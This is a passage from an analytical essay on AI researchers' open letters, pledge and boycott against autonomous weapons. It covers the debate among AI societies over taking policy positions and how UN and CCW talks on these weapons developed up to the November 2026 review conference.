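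The fullest record is a set of short essays published that December in *AI Matters*, the newsletter of the special interest group on AI at ACM, a computing society. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) reports that the panellists disagreed widely. Some encouraged AI organisations to speak on policy, some thought nobody could speak for the whole community, and some wanted societies to present only facts. All the panellists except Veloso contributed an essay, as did several people who hadn't been on the panel, including Walsh and Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president. The essays may differ from what people said in Buenos Aires, although Kambhampati's is almost word for word the statement he prepared for the panel.

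Russell made the strongest case for taking positions. He began by saying that the researchers who had signed the letter were speaking for themselves. Only a scientific society "with broad membership and a democratic constitution" should speak for AI, in his view, but some people thought that even such a society should never take a position on anything. He answered three reasons for caution:

- **Members who disagree may feel alienated.** A clear, deliberative and democratic procedure would reduce this risk.
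- **A society may damage its reputation by straying beyond its expertise.** Russell thought this was mostly a matter of common sense.
- **Policy belongs to governments.** A society that argues for a policy leaves the decision to the government, and the only policy it actually makes is for its own members.

Russell then gave reasons for AI societies to take a position. Scientists may know more than others about the harm an experiment or application could do, and if they don't regulate themselves, others may do it for them. Molecular biologists had regulated themselves in 1975 by accepting strict limits on some genetic experiments. Misuse can also ruin a field's reputation, and the media listen to a society more than to individual scientists. Russell listed societies that had taken positions, among them the American Medical Association, which forbids members to take part in executions, the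 American Physical Society on nuclear testing and the International Association for Cryptologic Research on mass surveillance. He asked AI societies only to consider adopting a policy on weapons, not to endorse a ban. But he argued that staying neutral wouldn't make them blameless, because "inaction is a form of action" and those who choose it are responsible for its predictable consequences.

Grosz had signed the same letter but objected to societies taking political stances. She argued that it is irresponsible to present a view as a society's opinion when only some of its members hold it. She asked who would decide what the society thinks, and how many members would have to disagree before the opinion was no longer the society's. She added that disputes over how to use AI often depend on facts about the area where it is used, which AI researchers may not know well. Members who wanted political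 action, she said, could work with organisations that exist to influence policy, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists.

She did want societies to do more to establish facts, preferably together. Her model was a book that two British academies published before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum to inform the debate without favouring either side. Signing the letter was consistent with her argument because she signed as an individual, though she used the title of an office she had once held at IJCAI.

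Dietterich and Kambhampati were closer to Grosz's view. Dietterich thought a membership organisation such as AAAI had "the most legitimacy" to speak for the field, but he saw no consensus on military AI. He therefore thought AAAI should organise debates and workshops, and he hoped its new ethics committee would publish papers that fairly presented every position. Kambhampati, who had complained that weapons dominated coverage of the conference, blamed AI researchers as well as outsiders for the public's preoccupation with doomsday. He thought a society's main job was to help members, lawmakers and the public debate an issue, not to take positions on members' behalf.

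AAAI wasn't neutral on every policy question, though. Dietterich mentioned another new committee, meant to encourage governments to fund AI research. Few AI researchers would object to that, so his test seems to be whether members agree, not whether the subject is political.

Wooldridge wanted AAAI, IJCAI and other societies to be much more active. He complained that their "silence has been deafening" on public figures' warnings that AI might soon threaten humanity's existence, but he was more cautious about weapons. He wrote that some researchers would find it unacceptable for a society to condemn weapons, and he saw some strength in their view that this was politics and not science. But he thought a society could still say what AI can and can't do, and alert governments to areas that needed attention. Wooldridge was IJCAI's president from 2015 to 2017, and no IJCAI statement on weapons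 is known from those years either.

Rossi, his predecessor, went further, arguing that an AI association should publish statements on the responsible use of AI after consulting its members, and that AAAI's ethics committee could propose positions for its executive council to take. She wanted the conferences themselves to do less and regularly make room for discussion of AI's ethics and effects on society, which is close to what IJCAI did in practice. Peter Stone of the University of Texas suggested surveying members on questions in the news and appointing a committee to speak for experts, as long as it also published minority opinions.

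Walsh did not ask AAAI to back the letter he had just helped to launch. He agreed that science should not be political, and wanted AAAI on the political stage to give "sound and impartial advice". Gini thought it was too early for the field to speak with one voice, and that society at large should decide which ethical values to build into machines. Charles Isbell and Michael Littman were the least worried about legitimacy. They wrote that AAAI could become the community's voice simply by speaking for it, and that people would follow if it did the job well.

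### Could IJCAI Inc. have spoken for AI researchers?

Russell has a good answer to Grosz's main objection if the organization is a society with members. The society can hold a vote and publish the result and, as Stone suggested, the minority's reasons, without misrepresenting anyone. Grosz's point about expertise is harder to answer. The 2015 letter's argument depends partly on how black markets work and whether states obey treaties, and a vote among AI researchers doesn't make them experts on either. Russell's appeal to common sense does little to settle where their expertise ends.

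IJCAI Inc. has no broad membership that could vote, so it doesn't meet Russell's condition. He named AAAI and the Japanese, French and British societies as groups that might speak for AI, but not IJCAI. He also wished for "a truly international AI society", so he presumably didn't think IJCAI was one. If ten trustees had endorsed a ban in the name of the world's AI researchers, they would have done what Grosz warned against. The cryptologists' association on Russell's list is more like IJCAI than the doctors' or physicists' groups are, since it also runs research conferences, but it has members.

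Russell's argument about inaction applies to IJCAI Inc. too, because it doesn't depend on membership. But it shows only that silence needs a justification, and the lack of a mandate is a decent one. IJCAI's silence probably did little harm in 2015 anyway, because thousands of researchers had already spoken for themselves and got plenty of coverage. Russell could fairly reply that much of the attention went to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

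The lack of a mandate can't fully explain IJCAI's silence, though. AAAI has members and elections, and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch asked it for a statement in January 2015, yet it isn't listed among the pledge's signatories. EurAI, a federation of national societies rather than individual researchers, did sign. IJCAI Inc. could perhaps have consulted national societies in a similar way.

IJCAI could also have made a rule about its own conduct, such as refusing sponsorship from companies that build autonomous weapons. The trustees would then have decided only what their organisation does, without claiming to know what other researchers think. Grosz's objection applies much less to such a rule. The pledge, too, was mostly a promise by its signatories about their own conduct.

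## What did the letters and the pledge change?

The 2015 letter gave the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots publicity and support from many experts. There's little evidence that the letters or the pledge changed what governments agreed to at the UN, and the companies of some prominent signatories have since moved closer to military work. Researchers got their quickest concrete result in 2018, when they threatened to boycott one university.

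### Effects on the Campaign

The Campaign was two years old when the first letter came out, and one of its member groups had recruited Russell. But it had little support among scientists compared with the thousands who signed in 2015, and it used the new names at once. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wrote in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) that the letter was "swelling the ranks" of its movement, and noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed along with 21 of his staff. That October, Walsh spoke at the Campaign's side event at the UN in New York.

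Ten years later, the Campaign still cited the researchers' support. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Stop Killer Robots listed "thousands of technology and artificial intelligence experts" among those who wanted a treaty, along with Nobel laureates and faith leaders. The passage doesn't name the letters, but they are the obvious source of that number.

The letters don't seem to have changed what the Campaign asked for. The 2015 signatories wanted to ban only "offensive" weapons, but Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017) called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, in a protocol that states would conclude by the end of 2019. Human Rights Watch (2022), a leading member, later wanted to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest, but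 there is no evidence that the letters led to this change.

Russell came to think a petition was not enough, partly because journalists kept illustrating the subject with the Terminator. In 2017, he and a film company made *Slaughterbots* with money from FLI. In the film, an arms manufacturer's chief executive shows off a tiny quadcopter that kills selected people, and unknown attackers then use such machines against the US Congress and university students. The film soon had millions of views, and Russell reports that stills from it gradually replaced the Terminator in the press. The film was less effective with diplomats. When Russell presented his case at the CCW that November, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

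### The KAIST boycott

In early 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April about 50 researchers, organised by Walsh, announced that they would not collaborate with any part of the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that KAIST soon gave a public assurance. The researchers called off the boycott within days.

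Fifty people thus got an answer when thousands of signatories had not. They made their demand of a single university, which could meet it with one statement. They could also threaten to withhold collaboration, which a research university needs from foreign colleagues, whereas neither open letter threatened governments with any consequence.

But the boycott's success is easy to overrate. KAIST said it had no intention of building autonomous weapons, so the researchers may have obtained a promise without stopping any work. A university gives up very little by making such a promise, whereas a treaty would require military powers to give up weapons they think they need. Russia, for example, would probably not change its policy if foreign professors stopped visiting.

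### The UN talks up to 2025

UN talks on autonomous weapons began before the 2015 letter, although some press accounts say the letter led to further talks, and Walsh made a similar claim in 2017. CCW states agreed in late 2013 to discuss the weapons, and they had met twice by the time the letter came out. Even the Campaign's launch-day article described the states' next decision, due that November, as whether to "continue and deepen" the talks.

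It's more plausible that the letter helped turn informal meetings into formal ones. In December 2016 the CCW's review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts. But the decision refers to recommendations from that April's expert meeting and doesn't mention the letter. A formal expert group is also a normal next step in the CCW. The letter may have influenced some of the diplomats who made the recommendations, though no known official document shows this.

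Belfield, a Cambridge researcher sympathetic to the activists, credits AI researchers with "key roles" in establishing the UN process. This could be true of researchers who worked with the Campaign from the start, but it doesn't show that a letter published after the process had begun played such a role.

In August 2018, FLI read a statement to the expert group on the signatories' behalf. Most states at that meeting called for a legally binding instrument, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the group works by consensus and could recommend only that it continue exploring "options". UNA-UK later blamed a small group of states, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia, for using the same rule to block progress towards regulation just before the 2021 review conference.

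The clearest official use of the three documents was outside the UN, in a resolution the European Parliament passed in September 2018 in favour of a treaty ban. The resolution's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, cites both letters and the pledge. The Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, correctly describes the 2017 letter as a request to prevent an arms race.

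The documents reached legislators but probably didn't change the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* records that on 5 July 2018, two weeks before the pledge, the European Parliament had already voted 390 to 103 to call for negotiations on a ban. The resolution's sponsors also had other sources. The University of Pretoria's *European Parliament resolution to ban killer robots cites UP Law research* (2018) names the work of its law professor Christof Heyns as one of the main ones. In any case, the Parliament has no vote in the CCW.

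In 2022 Russell predicted that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority, and the following year it did. In October 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, jointly called for new international law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. The Assembly then adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots traced to a joint statement by 70 states the year before. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create an additional forum for discussing the weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

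The Assembly's disarmament committee passed a third resolution in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5. Its text, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), expresses concern about "an emerging arms race", a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. These concerns are close to the argument of the 2015 letter, and they are the best sign that the researchers' view of the problem has become common among governments. They are weak evidence that governments got this view from the researchers, because people have had the same worries about many other new weapons.

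### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's next review conference, in Geneva, was a chance to start negotiating a treaty. In 2023 states had asked the expert group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains. The group finished on 4 September 2026. Its elements call for a responsible chain of human command, suitable limits on target types and on an attack's duration and area, and, where feasible, a way to switch the weapon off. They also state that responsibility can't pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on bans, such as one on autonomous weapons that target people.

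Governments came to Geneva with very different plans for the next step. The plans in the table come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document and working papers.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
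| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In its paper, the United States argued that states could put a non-binding document into effect without waiting for ratification and could revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Arkin was already making part of this argument before the first letter.

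Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and gives the most detailed account of how the plan failed. By Thursday evening, the plan's key phrases were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night, its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

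News agency reports broadly confirm this. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also described a softened agreement to extend the talks for two years. The same three countries, along with North Korea and Belarus, had voted against that autumn's General Assembly resolution. It passed in committee by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions, including China's.

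The expert group will meet again in March 2027. It must now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, which is some progress. It must also recommend whether states should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol, but it still has to work by consensus, so any of the three opponents can block the recommendation. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines got their 1997 treaty by leaving the CCW, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty.

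### How many states support a treaty

The number of supporting states seems to have risen enormously since 2017, but the published counts measure different commitments. A state that wants a "legally binding instrument" may want only to regulate autonomous weapons, and a state that votes for a General Assembly resolution may want only more talks. The counts appear to fall from 90 in Human Rights Watch (2023) to 76 in Human Rights Watch (2026), but the first covers states in favour of a binding instrument and the second covers states ready to start negotiations.

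Stop Killer Robots' two totals for supporting states in November 2026 also differ. The group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total midway through the review conference, while Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports the group's worldwide total as 130. The CCW has only 128 members, so the larger figure must include states outside it.

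| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | A ban | Press release for the 2017 letter |
| 2018 | 26 | A ban | Press release for the pledge |
| 2019 | 28 | A ban | The Campaign |
| December 2021 | 66 | A binding instrument | UNA-UK |
| Spring 2022 | 30 | A treaty ban | Russell |
| May 2023 | At least 90 | A binding instrument | Human Rights Watch |
| September 2026 | 76 | A move to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
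| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument | Edwards |

The number of states supporting a complete ban, the policy closest to what the 2015 letter requested, grew by only eleven in about five years. After that, support grew mostly for binding rules of some kind.

### Whether signatories kept their word

Only the 2018 pledge covered its signatories' own conduct. Someone who signed only the 2015 letter and later takes a military contract may be inconsistent but hasn't broken a promise.

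Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and Hassabis signed it personally. Google, which owns DeepMind, did not sign. It had already published its own AI principles, which ruled out weapons, in June 2018, a month before the pledge. Belfield links those principles to an internal protest in which 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google also decided not to renew its Maven contract. As at KAIST, the objectors had leverage because they could withhold their skills, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive. Belfield quotes Hassabis's advice that researchers should "vote with their feet".

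In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons commitment from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. This doesn't show that DeepMind broke the pledge. The old principle covered weapons in general, whereas the pledge covers only those that kill people without human intervention, and DeepMind's promise doesn't bind Google, its parent company. But DeepMind develops the models that Google sells. If Google sold them for use in autonomous weapons, DeepMind could keep its promise only on a very narrow reading of "support".

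Elon Musk endorsed the first letter and signed both the second letter and the pledge. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of drones that obey spoken commands. Neither company signed the pledge, so neither can break it. Still, Musk has far more control over SpaceX than DeepMind has over Google, so it's harder for him to say that the company's work isn't his. Whether it is the kind of work he renounced depends on whether a person or the drones choose the targets. A spoken order could name each target or leave the choice to the drones.

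The pledge can't settle either case because signatories judge their own compliance. Unlike the letters, it did give critics a specific promise to hold signatories to. But there's no good evidence that the pledge has stopped a company from doing what it wanted.

### Russell's and Walsh's own assessments

Russell thinks the movement made a strategic mistake early on by concentrating on accidental targeting, such as a robot that shoots a child with a toy gun. The American and British delegations could answer that better technology would make fewer errors. In his view, the argument over accuracy distracted both sides from the danger that a few people could launch enormous numbers of weapons. This focus was mostly absent from the letters, since the 2015 signatories had put the arms race first. But the expert group's 2026 elements are still mainly about obeying the existing laws of war, so the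 letter's emphasis on the arms race didn't prevail in Geneva.

But he doesn't think a better argument would have been enough. By 2022 he had concluded that merit plays "at best a secondary role" in arms control, and that repeating one's position more energetically doesn't help when opponents "have all the cards". By opponents he meant chiefly the American and Russian governments. On the night of 20 November 2026, Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which supports his view, at least on Russia.

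Walsh has been more hopeful, reporting that UN officials listen when scientists take a common position. The scientists never fully agreed, as Arkin's objections show, but the officials do seem to have listened. Guterres has called for a ban since at least 2019. This is compatible with Russell's view because UN officials can put a subject on the agenda and press for a deadline, but they cannot vote in the CCW.
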